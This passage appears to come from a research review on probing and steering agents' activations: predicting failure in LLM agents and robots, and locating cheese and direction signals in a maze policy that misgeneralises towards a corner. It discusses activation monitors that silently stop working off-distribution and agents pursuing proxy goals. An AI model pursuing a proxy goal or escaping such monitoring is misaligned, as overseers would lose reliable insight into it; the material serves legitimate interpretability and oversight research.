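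The interventions test this dependence at the decision square. The experimenter takes activations from a run where the mouse chose the cheese and inserts them into a run where it chose the corner, with the same walls in both runs. The experimenter should replace only the direction or channels that the probe reads, because replacing a whole layer would make everything after it the same as in the first run and would prove little. The main measurement is the change in the probability that the mouse's first step is towards the cheese. The experimenter should also check whether the mouse can still find its way afterwards.

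| Replacement | Ablation | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the mouse to the cheese | Makes it choose the cheese less often | The policy uses this information to choose a destination |
| Sends the mouse to the cheese | Has little effect | The information can steer the mouse, but other activations probably carry it too |
| Has little effect | Makes it choose the cheese less often | The activations are necessary for the choice but cannot change it alone |
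| Has little effect | Has little effect | The probe may be reading information that only the critic uses, or that nothing uses |
| Makes the mouse wander | Makes the mouse wander | The intervention has damaged its ability to navigate, so the result says little about its goal |

Interventions are still useful when a destination probe fails, because the network might encode the destination in another layer or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. If replacing a group of channels redirects the mouse even though no linear probe can read the destination from them, the information is there in some other form. If neither method finds anything, the result applies only to the layers and time steps tested.

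## How well activations predict success and failure

A language-model agent acts by writing commands, and it may keep writing them long after it can no longer complete its task. If its activations could be used to predict failure early, an operator could stop the attempt and skip the remaining steps. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with three small open models in two text environments. In TextCraft, the agent works through recipes to make an item. In WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that matches a request.

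An episode consists of rounds, each with an observation and a command. At the end of each command, Ruan and colleagues recorded the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model updates and passes to the next. They recorded it at layer 28 of Qwen3-1.7B, layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. They collected 800 episodes for each combination of model and environment, fitted a linear probe for each round, and tested each probe on tasks that were not used to fit it.

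In TextCraft, the probes were already good in the first round, with an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 in the first round to 0.896 in the third and above 0.92 later. For Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, the probe was near chance for two rounds before it became informative. A classifier that used only the agent's visible behaviour, such as the length of its output and the number of error messages, was barely better than chance in the first round. Adding these features to the probe did not improve it.

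The reasons for the differences are only partly clear. Llama needed special instructions to write valid WebShop commands, so its early failures may reflect trouble with both the command format and understanding the request, and the experiment could not separate the two. For each model, Ruan and colleagues used the same layer in both environments, though it may suit one environment better than the other.

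Using the probes to stop episodes early saved computation. With a rule designed to let 90% of successful episodes finish, early stopping reduced the generated text by 60.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B in TextCraft and by 24.7% for Llama in WebShop.

### Hard tasks or failing attempts

As with easy and hard mazes, these probes may be detecting that a task is difficult, for example because it has a long recipe, even when they were not trained on that task. The comparison with behavioural features does not rule this out, because none of those features describes the content of the task.

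The pooled scores provide almost no evidence about whether activations can distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task. TextCraft had 100 tasks with eight episodes each, so at most 1% of the success–failure pairs in the first round come from the same task. A pooled AUROC of 0.86 is therefore compatible with either guessing or perfect prediction within every task, since going from one to the other would raise the score by at most 0.005.

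Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues made the within-task comparison for two larger models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had each attempted the same 500 programming tasks ten times. They fitted linear probes at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 to activations taken after the first, third, fifth and tenth turns. The comparison used 142 tasks for Laguna and 174 for Qwen, each with both successful and failed attempts.

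The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one combination of layer and turn, in Qwen, differed from chance after correction for the number of tests, with an AUROC of 0.551. On Laguna's runs, a baseline that used only the run's length so far scored 0.502 to 0.503, so the activations improved on it by about 0.01.

The probing method itself seems sound. The activations revealed a run's length almost exactly and could identify which code repository the agent was working on, and a test feature that encoded the outcome gave an AUROC of 1. But the sample was too small to detect a weak signal. For Laguna, the standard error was 0.0193, so the smallest effect that the test had an 80% chance of detecting was

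$$0.5 + 2.80 \times 0.0193 = 0.554$$

A true within-task AUROC of 0.53 could easily have gone unnoticed.

These results weaken the claim that first-round activations show that an attempt is going wrong, but they don't refute it for the agents that Ruan and colleagues studied. Over a third of those agents' episodes ended within two rounds, so an early command could affect the outcome much more than the first turn of a long programming run does. Within-task prediction also improved later in programming runs. In a fixed set of 63,657 runs by Llama-3 models, a behaviour-based predictor's AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

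Weaker agents may also be more predictable. Across 17 models, the within-task AUROC of behavioural predictors ranged from 0.832 for the weakest to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The agents in TextCraft and WebShop were small, so their activations might contain a real signal about individual attempts. The rise from 0.591 to 0.896 in WebShop fits this possibility, because the agent has the shopping request from the start. But the pages it visits also differ between requests and could reveal more about difficulty as the episode goes on.

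Ruan and colleagues ran each task four or eight times, so their data could settle this. Until someone compares those repeated attempts, their results are good evidence that activations predict which tasks an agent tends to fail, but weak evidence that they predict which attempts will fail. When used for early stopping, a probe that mainly recognises hard tasks will mostly stop attempts at those tasks, including the few that would have succeeded. In simulations with the programming data, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early stopping helped only when within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget.

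Both groups tested their probes on new tasks of the same kind, and Ruan and colleagues expect that the probes would need new labelled data if the distribution changed. Neither group can distinguish an incompetent agent from one that pursues a proxy goal. A WebShop agent that efficiently bought the cheapest item regardless of the request would receive the same failure label as one that kept writing invalid commands.

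### Whether a step worked

Building matched cases is one way to remove differences between tasks. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Claim Laundering* for decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options without writing text. Such a model might decide whether a phone agent should stop because its task is complete. The model receives the goal, a record of the agent's actions and a text description of the screen. In one pair of cases, both records contained the same note that the last step had succeeded, but only one screen confirmed it.

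Probes at intermediate layers distinguished successful steps from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 on phone apps they had not been fitted on. The models' own probabilities of stopping scored only 0.51 to 0.61. Across all the phone cases, including those without a success note, the probes scored 0.77 to 0.80 and a classifier given only the text scored 0.59. In WebShop and ALFWorld, a text environment with household tasks, the probes and the text classifier both scored 1. Failed steps there left obvious traces, such as the message "Nothing happens."

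When a step had failed but the record contained a false success note, the models nevertheless acted as though the step had worked in 53% to 100% of cases. Activation patching in a 32-layer model suggests that this happened because the record's influence grew in the last layers, even though the evidence from the screen was present in the middle of the network. In the phone cases, replacing the activations at layer 24 restored 60% of the screen's effect on the decision and 25% of the note's effect. By layer 30, it restored 62% of the note's effect.

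A success note resembles a proxy goal because it usually accompanies success but can be wrong. The probe's labels record whether the step worked, not which cue the model followed, so the probe can detect a failed step without showing whether the model relied on the note or misread the screen.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested whether probes work outside the data used to build them. A probe fitted to artificial phone screens scored only 0.63 on real ones. In live WebShop episodes, they made 30% of actions fail silently and used a probe to block purchases when the previous step seemed to have failed. Without a probe, the agent succeeded in 8.5% of episodes. A probe fitted to the matched cases blocked 95% of purchases and lowered success to 2.5%, while one fitted to the agent's own states on other shopping goals raised it to 13.5%. The probe fitted to the matched cases had been perfect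 on held-out goals, but the live agent's records and page sequences differed from those in the matched cases.

### Robots and the point of no return

A warning of failure is most useful while the agent can still recover. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, studied such warnings in OpenVLA-7B, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They ran it on ten simulated tasks, such as putting two coffee pots on a stove, with 50 starting states for each. It succeeded in 51.6% of the 500 runs, and the others ended after 520 steps.

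One linear probe used layer 0 activations, averaged over the image and the previous 40 steps. On 95 held-out runs, its AUROC was 0.80 over all time steps and about 0.68 in the first 80. Another probe used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as 2,048 features with at most 64 active at once. This probe scored 0.81.

To estimate whether the robot could still recover, Rogers and colleagues restored saved states of the simulator and let the model finish the task four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. Recoverability is the fraction of these continuations that succeed:

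$$\hat{R}_t = \frac{\text{successful continuations from step } t}{4}$$

The point of no return is the first tested state after which this estimate stays at 0.1 or below. With four continuations, that means none of them succeeds. Before this point, the probe on sparse features had an AUROC of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.79. The probe on the original activations scored 0.65.

Raising an alarm above a chosen failure probability involves a trade-off:

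| Alarm threshold | False alarms among successes | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The time limit makes the point of no return uncertain. When fewer than 100 steps remained, 0.2% of continuations succeeded, compared with 18% to 23% when 200 remained. Rogers and colleagues therefore excluded points of no return after step 420, which left 25 failures in the comparison. In one case, random actions also delayed the estimated point of no return because they sometimes freed the robot when it was stuck against the roof of a microwave.

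Differences between tasks could explain much of the early signal. Task success rates ranged from 12% to 80%, and the same ten tasks appeared in the fitting and test data. Ranking all 500 runs only by their task's failure rate gives an AUROC of about 0.70. This is close to both the early score and the score before the point of no return, although those scores come from a different mix of runs. The activations came from the start of the network and were averaged over the image, so they could easily reveal which objects were on the table.

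Some individual features correspond to recognisable problems. Of the 30 runs with the highest activation of one feature, 29 failed, often with the arm almost motionless near the object it should have picked up. These look like capability failures, but the study included no competing goal that could expose misleading behaviour. The held-out runs started from different states than the fitting runs but used the same ten tasks, so they did not test the probe on new tasks. Rogers and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mahato and Ren in which OpenVLA's activations predicted near-term failure when the images changed, which is a closer test of robustness.

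### Agents that need memory

*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (Hayes, 2026) studies agents that need memory, unlike a convolutional mouse that can see its whole maze. On a 7 × 7 grid, the agents had to collect three resources and avoid three threats within 40 steps, using noisy directions to the nearest resource and threat. An episode counted as a success only if the agent collected all three resources, hit fewer than three threats and wasted few attempts at collecting.

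Hayes fitted probes to agents' activity early in each episode to predict later success. The agents included recurrent networks, which carry activations from one step to the next, and spiking networks, whose units build up a signal over time and then fire. The AUROC ranged from 0.715 for the recurrent agent to 0.802 for one of the spiking agents, while probes with shuffled labels scored about 0.5.

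Comparing different kinds of input shows how little of this prediction required the learned activations:

| Information given to the probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| A fading record of recent observations | 0.841 |
| The action probabilities and related outputs | 0.791 |
| The internal dynamics used for the main results | 0.760 |
| The observations | 0.757 |
| The recurrent or spiking core alone | 0.660 |

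Hayes built the fading record into the agents, so they did not have to learn it. This record predicted success better than the internal dynamics did, and the internal dynamics were barely better predictors than the observations. The activations encode something about the outcome, but most of that information may already be in the agent's observations.

Detecting which versions of the environment were harder could also have raised the probes' scores. Hayes used ten versions, some with missing or delayed information, and the best success rate was 98.1% in the basic version and zero in the hardest. The probes were tested on agents from other training runs, but only in versions of the environment that they had been fitted on.

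Easier prediction also does not mean that an agent is more competent. The recurrent agent performed best overall but had the lowest AUROC. Hayes also disabled parts of the trained networks or their inputs. The success rate and the probe's score both fell in only 13 of 55 combinations of agent and change. A damaged agent can become easier to predict if it always fails in the same way.

None of the environments had a proxy goal that the agents could have learned instead of collecting resources. There could still be different kinds of failure, since an agent that collects nothing gets the same label as one that collects everything but hits too many threats.

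### Maps and plans in text mazes

Explaining failure in more detail requires more than a probability of success. Arghal and colleagues tried to decode information about the maze and the model's next moves from GPT-OSS-20B's activations.

The researchers recorded the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23, before and after the model reasoned in text about its next move. For each square, they gave a probe the activations and the square's coordinates, and trained it to identify the square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the maze. On 11 × 11 mazes, a small neural network probe labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, while a linear probe labelled 39.1% correctly. The decoded maps were blurry, often with several neighbouring squares labelled as the goal. But the single most likely position was less than two steps from the true one on average, even in 15 × 15 mazes.

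Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves in the real maze were optimal on that map. Such moves could be sensible responses to a mistaken map, but the percentage does not show how many errors a mistaken map caused, because some moves would match a wrong map by chance. When the goal lies diagonally across open space, for example, two of the four directions can be equally good.

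They also trained a decoder to predict the next ten moves all at once, which prevents it from using one predicted move to help guess the next. The decoder identified the next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards. Longer plans were easier to recover before the reasoning, when the decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would achieve this about 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because a route often continues in the same direction. Information about the maze also became harder to decode after reasoning, with map accuracy falling from 75% to 60%.

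The test covered many layouts, with mazes of different sizes and numbers of walls, though all came from the same generator. It also did more than an outcome probe to separate a mistaken map from a poor decision. But the probed mazes had only one goal. Arghal and colleagues did not probe the mazes with the useless key, where the model's tendency to head for the key had given the clearest behavioural evidence of a competing influence. So they did not test whether the activations show when the model is heading for the key.

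The probing results also don't show that the model uses the decoded map in the form that the probe reads. In preliminary activation patching, changing a single layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect on the model's actions. The actions changed only when the patch covered all layers at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at those just before the action.

### Prediction errors under a changed appearance

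Some agents contain a world model, a network that predicts how each possible action will change the situation. A planner uses these predictions to choose actions that should lead to the goal. Large prediction errors might seem to be a warning that the agent will fail, especially in unfamiliar surroundings.

*stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared predicted and actual activations in two world models on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. It used 256 trajectories for each of four settings, ranging from expert demonstrations used in training to random behaviour with changes in colours, shapes, sizes and background. For both models, prediction errors generally grew as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped.

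The planners failed more often when the surroundings changed. In a separate test, changing the background colour lowered one world model's success rate from 50.8% to 6.0%. A large prediction error may therefore show that a situation is unfamiliar without showing whether the plan will fail there. Maes and colleagues suggest that the failures come more from the unfamiliar inputs than from the size of the error.

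The activations may still contain information about the outcome despite the overlap. The error measure averages over all the activations, so it could miss an important mistake in a few of them, such as those that encode the block's angle. A fitted probe might detect such a mistake. The experiment tested changed environments directly, but it did not distinguish an inaccurate prediction from a plan that pursued the wrong goal.

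### Moving a lunar lander between regions

The studies so far mostly show correlations between activations and outcomes. Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas had earlier tried to change the outcome by steering an agent towards different activations, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control* (2024). They used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. They trained two policies that generally did well, but one sometimes let the spacecraft fall without firing its main engine, and the other sometimes got stuck hovering.

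For each failure, they used a two-dimensional map of the second-to-last layer's activations to find a successful episode that began nearby. They took a later point from the success as the target *z*\*, then calculated a sequence of engine commands that would minimise

$$\lVert z^{*} - \pi_L(x_T) \rVert$$

Here *x*<sub>T</sub> is the spacecraft's physical state at the end of the manoeuvre, including its position, speed and angle. π<sub>L</sub> is the part of the network that turns this state into activations. The researchers applied the commands in place of the policy's own actions, then let the policy take over again. They also did the reverse, steering successful episodes towards activations from failed ones.

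| Policy and direction | Reward without the manoeuvre | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|
| First policy, failure to success | −115 | +241 |
| Second policy, failure to success | −58 | +228 |
| First policy, success to failure | +245 | −116 |
| Second policy, success to failure | +233 | −79 |

A reward of 200 counts as solving the task, so the manoeuvre reversed the outcome in all four cases. The chosen regions of activations were therefore useful targets for control, and corresponded to situations in which these policies would succeed or fail.

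Remman and colleagues moved the spacecraft and never edited the activations directly, so the experiment does not show that the activations caused the change. The spacecraft's new position, speed and angle changed both the activations and the difficulty of landing. In the first rescue, the commands slowed the fall and brought the spacecraft closer to upright, which would help almost any policy. A stronger test would leave the spacecraft where it was and replace only the activations. Another would steer it to an equally favourable physical state with very different activations. If the spacecraft still landed successfully in that second test, reaching the target region would not have been necessary.

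The evidence also comes from only two policies and a few selected episodes, with no comparison manoeuvres of similar size. Remman and colleagues removed the random forces from the simulation and did not test the method on changed terrain. In both original failures, the policy seemed unable to control the landing, and the task contained no proxy goal for it to pursue. The experiment therefore concerns the difference between competent and incompetent control, and does not show whether moving activations could change which goal an agent pursues.

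## Goal signals inside a maze-solving network

Mini and colleagues studied a maze-solving network that allows a more direct test than the lunar lander, because they edited its activations without moving the mouse. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained with the cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares.

The regression on three distances showed that the mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner is fairly regular. In one maze, the mouse makes a four-square detour to pick up cheese on its way to the corner. In another, it skips cheese that would require only a two-square detour, apparently because that cheese is further from the corner.

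Other agents can be harder to predict. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals, often for no reason the researchers could identify. But if the maze's layout influences the mouse's choice, the network must compute something about the cheese or the corner that depends on the layout, which researchers can look for layer by layer.

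### The cheese in the early layers

Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, displayed each channel of the first convolutional layer as an image. They saw activity at walls, paths and corners, but no channel responded specifically to the mouse or the cheese. In a later layer, several channels were active near the mouse, but none responded specifically to the cheese. One explanation they considered was that the network ignored the cheese because it was always in roughly the same place during training.

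Trim and Grayston found the information with a second method. They treated each position in the first layer as a list of 64 numbers, one from each channel, and grouped positions with similar lists. This can work better than viewing one channel at a time because some features only stand out when channels are combined. In the input image, for example, a yellow pixel is high in both red and green, so neither colour alone distinguishes it from everything else in the maze. The first-layer groups corresponded to straight paths, corners, the mouse and the cheese. The mouse and cheese positions were too scattered to form tight clusters, so Trim and Grayston had to identify them by comparing them with the input.

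The study examined only a few mazes, and it is unsurprising that an early layer preserves a brightly coloured object. But the comparison is a useful warning that a network can represent the cheese even if no single channel is devoted to it.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

By the middle of the network, some channels track the cheese's location. After eight convolutional layers, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese and looked at the channels that changed. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere, and when they moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. They inspected all 128 channels and found eleven that behaved like this.

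Setting channel 55 to zero slightly but reliably weakened the mouse's tendency to go to the cheese, with no other visible effect. To find out whether the eleven channels influence behaviour through the location of the cheese in particular, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with values from other mazes:

1. Take a maze and note the mouse's most likely action at the decision square.
2. Generate a second maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place, and record the eleven channels there.
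3. Run the network on the first maze again with those recorded values in place of its own, and see whether the most likely action changes.
4. Repeat with a second maze that has its cheese somewhere else.

If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, step 3 should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40% when it was elsewhere. The channels therefore affect the choice largely through the location of the cheese, though the 11% suggests they also carry some other information.

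The 40% is hard to interpret by itself. Moving the cheese may not change the best move, since the new location may be along the same branch. A mouse already heading for the corner may also ignore the cheese in either place. A useful comparison would be how often the action changes when the experimenter moves the real cheese to the same locations.

Averaged over every free square in 30 mazes, the effect was much smaller:

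| Channels replaced | Change in action probabilities, cheese in the same place | Change, cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese was elsewhere, as expected. But Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is smaller than it would be if the channels carried only the cheese's location. They may also have selected channels with unusually large effects of every kind, which would explain the 0.88%. The average also hides large changes at important squares, because most squares are in corridors where the mouse has only one sensible way to go.

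### Steering the mouse with one activation

In the next experiment, Mini and colleagues created a false cheese signal by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen square. They then let the network compute its action as usual. The mouse often went to the area around that square, even when this meant ignoring real cheese.

To measure the effect across whole mazes, they removed the cheese and calculated a normalised path probability for every square. If the shortest path to a square takes *t* steps, this is

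$$P_{\mathrm{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where π(*a*ᵢ | *sᵢ*) is the probability of the correct move at step *i*. It is the geometric mean of the probabilities along the path, so a long path does not score lower merely because it is long. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. Spreading a weaker signal over many channels therefore worked slightly better than putting a strong one in a single channel.

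The normalised path probability gives every step equal weight, although the choice of destination may depend on only one of them, so these figures are not success rates. For example, if the mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.95 at 19 squares of a 20-step path but only 0.05 at the decision square, it will almost always take the wrong branch, yet the normalised path probability will be 0.82.

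The steering works best for squares near the path from the mouse's starting point in the bottom left to the top right corner, and it becomes less effective in larger mazes. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers guessed that editing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. When Mini and colleagues inserted natural activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead.

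The edit therefore adds an attraction that competes with the network's existing tendency to go towards the corner, rather than simply setting a new destination. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reached a similar conclusion about another small agent. It looked for a general ability to reason about goals that could be pointed at a new target, but found only reflexes tied to particular goals, which could be partly redirected.

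### Seeing the cheese and going to it

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their original account asked why it was not simply the network's belief about where the cheese is. The reply was that "cheese-seeking motivation" means any part of the computation that draws the mouse towards a location that tracks the cheese's position, a definition that includes channel 55.

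Channel 55 does not necessarily show which goal the mouse is pursuing. The mouse sometimes ignores an edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so the channel can mark a place that the mouse has no tendency to visit. A destination probe fitted to the eleven channels could still do better than always predicting that the mouse gets the cheese, because the channels show how far the cheese is from the top right square. That distance alone predicts with 77.3% accuracy whether the mouse gets the cheese.

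Another of the group's experiments helps distinguish belief from motivation. Let *a*(*x*) be the activations when the mouse is at square *x* and the cheese is present, and *a*₀(*x*) the activations without the cheese. The "cheese vector" is the difference at the starting square *s*:

$$v = a(s) - a_0(s)$$

Subtracting *v* at the starting square gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese, so the result there is trivial. At any other square,

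$$a(x) - v = a_0(x) + \Big[\big(a(x) - a_0(x)\big) - \big(a(s) - a_0(s)\big)\Big]$$

The term in square brackets is how much the cheese's contribution changes as the mouse moves. If this change is small, subtracting the same vector at every mouse position should cancel the cheese's contribution.

In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes, though not all, the mouse then behaved as if there were no cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze. Random changes of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so disturbance alone does not explain the result.

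Adding the cheese vector had no effect, unlike subtracting it. If the vector encoded how strongly the mouse was drawn to cheese, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more often. The asymmetry therefore favours the interpretation that the vector encodes the presence of cheese at a certain place, since adding it would then only repeat information the network already has.

Mini and colleagues also made a "top-right vector" by opening a path to the extreme top right of a maze and subtracting the original maze's activations from the new ones. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to do so, which suggests that the vector does not capture everything that draws the mouse there. When they added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both effects appeared, so the two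 influences on the mouse are at least partly separable at this layer.

Trim and Grayston found further signs that the network can detect the cheese without moving the mouse towards it. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that most affect the network's output. In one maze, the map strongly highlighted the area around the cheese, but the mouse moved in the opposite direction, towards the top right. To test whether the corner was a stopping point on the way to the cheese, they started the mouse there. It moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability below 10%.

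They also tested whether the mouse was attracted to the corner or just preferred to go up. In a maze without cheese, it moved up with a probability above 80%, which fits both explanations. In another maze, where going left led closer to the corner and going up led away from the route there, it went left with a probability of 96%. Each test used a single maze, so the results don't show how common the behaviour is. Saliency maps are also limited because they can show that the cheese affects the output, but not whether it attracts the mouse.

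### Channels for "up" and "right"

The middle layers represent places, but the network must eventually choose a move. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, Betley (2023) studied the same network's last convolutional layer, just before the network flattens the grids into a single list. Betley made two mazes that differed by one wall, so that the route to the cheese led up in one and right in the other, then looked for the channels whose activations differed most between the two mazes.

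Channel 121 stood out because, across four rotations of the two mazes, its activations summed to 36.7 and 35.3 when the route to the cheese led up, and to no more than 10.4 otherwise. Betley used the sum because the only visible pattern in the grid was high values around the mouse. Other channels seemed to represent other directions, such as "right" (channel 73) and "left" (channel 112), or combinations such as "down or left". Betley confirmed the interpretation on random mazes only for channels 121 and 73.

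The main test used 25 × 25 mazes with the mouse at the decision square and the channel's sum above 30. For channel 121, it used 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere. The table shows where the signalled direction led and whether it was the mouse's most likely move.

| Signal and location of the cheese | Leads to cheese, mouse follows | Leads to corner, mouse follows | Leads to cheese, mouse does not follow | Leads to corner, mouse does not follow |
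|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Up", cheese in the training region | 99.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.3% |
| "Up", cheese elsewhere | 34.7% | 60.4% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| "Right", cheese in the training region | 98% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| "Right", cheese elsewhere | 33% | 65% | 0% | 2% |

In familiar mazes, a high value in channel 121 almost always means that the cheese is up. When the cheese is outside the training region, a high value usually means that the corner is up, but the mouse still goes up 95% of the time. Channel 73 gives nearly the same result. When its value is high in those mazes, the cheese is to the right in 33% of cases, and the mouse goes right towards the corner in 65%.

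A monitor that treats a high value in channel 121 as a sign that the mouse is on its way to the cheese would be right 99.5% of the time in the first set of mazes. In the second set, the signal points to the cheese in only 39.1% of cases, and the value alone would not show that the monitor had stopped working.

Betley cautions that the contrast between the two sets is probably exaggerated. In mazes with the cheese in the training region, the decision square is closer on average to both the cheese and the corner, and Betley did not control for this. Some of the drop may therefore come from greater distances rather than the cheese's new location. A fairer comparison would match decision squares by their distance from each destination. It also matters how often each destination lies up or to the right, since the mouse starts in the bottom left and must generally move in those directions to reach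 the opposite corner.

### Switching off "up"

Channel 121 might cause the mouse to go up, or it might only reflect a decision that other activations carry to the output. Betley tested this by setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom right corner. The mouse rarely needs to go up to reach that corner, so removing an "up" signal should help it.

The original network found the cheese in 40% of the mazes and the altered one in 52%:

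| | Original network found the cheese | Original network did not |
|---|---|---|
| Altered network found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Altered network did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

The mouse samples its moves, so some results would change between two runs even without an edit. But chance alone should produce about as many losses as gains, and there were 157 gains and 35 losses. Channel 121 therefore influences the mouse's movements.

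The mouse could have improved without pursuing cheese more strongly. The cheese was in the bottom right, so any edit that weakened upward movement without disrupting navigation could have helped. Running the same ablation with the cheese in the top left could distinguish between two explanations. If the edit only removes a push upwards, the mouse should get worse at finding the cheese there, because it has to go up to reach it. If the edit removes a preference for the corner over the cheese, the mouse should do better there too.

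Betley also set 16 important channels to zero at once in one of the original mazes. The mouse's action probabilities changed considerably, but it would still have gone to the cheese. The test was crude, as Betley points out, because some of these channels never come near zero in normal use. Channel 7 of this layer, for example, ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero creates a state the network never produces by itself.

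### Where the destination disappears

Together, the experiments suggest that eleven channels halfway through the network record where the cheese is, and that later layers combine this with the walls, the mouse's position and the attraction of the corner. At least two channels in the last convolutional layer seem to signal a direction without indicating what lies in that direction. The network can therefore produce the same "up" signal in a misleading failure as in a successful pursuit of the cheese.

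Betley interprets the results to mean that several components each push for an action, some towards the cheese and some towards the corner, and that the stronger total push wins. The misgeneralisation would then come from components that are reliable in training but not elsewhere. Another possibility is that earlier layers have already chosen the corner and channel 121 passes on the resulting direction. The channel would then be working correctly, and the cause of the misgeneralisation would be earlier in the network. Betley's data don't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that the channel's activation will be high when the mouse is about to go up.

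The figures for channel 121 suggest that other activations matter too. With the cheese outside the training region, the mouse followed the "up" signal in 99% of cases where the signal led to the corner, but in only 89% where it led to the cheese. Something else in the network apparently overrode the signal more often when it led to the cheese. Those other activations might reveal the destination even though channel 121 does not. But channel 73 showed no such difference, so the pattern may be peculiar to channel 121.

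More direct evidence of unidentified circuits comes from the middle of the network. Moving the real cheese to a square attracted the mouse there more strongly than editing all eleven channels did. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of tracking the cheese. This is plausible, but editing one activation per channel also poorly reproduces the effect of real cheese on those channels, and their 16 × 16 grid does not line up exactly with the game's 25 × 25 squares. Inserting the complete natural pattern into the eleven channels, while leaving the rest of the network without cheese, would measure how much of the effect those channels account for.

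If other circuits carry the cheese's location, they could also carry it past the middle layers. Betley interpreted only a few of the last convolutional layer's many channels, so the destination may be readable from a combination of the others even if it is absent from channels 121 and 73. A destination probe on the whole layer, using mazes balanced for the direction of the cheese branch, could test this.

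*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examined a network that plays Sokoban and found channels for pushing boxes up, down, left and right. Each is active on the squares from which the agent would push a box in that direction. Because these channels record location as well as direction, several together can trace a route. By contrast, the maze network's channel 121 has high values only around the mouse, which shows the next step but not where the route ends.

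The clean direction channels may partly depend on how Procgen builds mazes. Betley noticed that a square is always open if both its coordinates are even and always a wall if both are odd. The mouse can therefore move only up or down from some squares and only left or right from others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the task places blocks at random instead, so researchers could check whether the channels still appear in agents trained on it.

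It is also uncertain why the corner signal survived training. Betley guessed that the mouse learned to go to the corner first and to the cheese later, and that training stopped before it had lost the first goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* shows that goals from an early stage of training can persist through a later one, which makes this guess more plausible. However, the agents in that paper received a new goal partway through training, whereas the mouse had the same reward throughout. Examining saved copies of the maze network from different points in training would test the guess directly.

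### Other networks and several targets

Mini and colleagues also examined the behaviour of 13 other networks, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15. They tested each network on about 550 mazes. In all 13, the mouse was less likely to get the cheese when the cheese was further from the top right or more steps from the decision square. The effect of straight-line distance from the decision square disappeared in three networks and reversed in one. This comparison covered only behaviour, so it does not show that the other networks also have cheese-tracking channels. The detailed results on channels 55, 73 and 121 all come from one trained network.

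Later work on Heist suggests that the form of the signal can change when an agent has several targets. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach the gem. The experimenters trained a smaller network, with five convolutional layers, on an unlimited supply of levels. When they removed the locks, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time, so it had apparently learned the order as well as the final goal.

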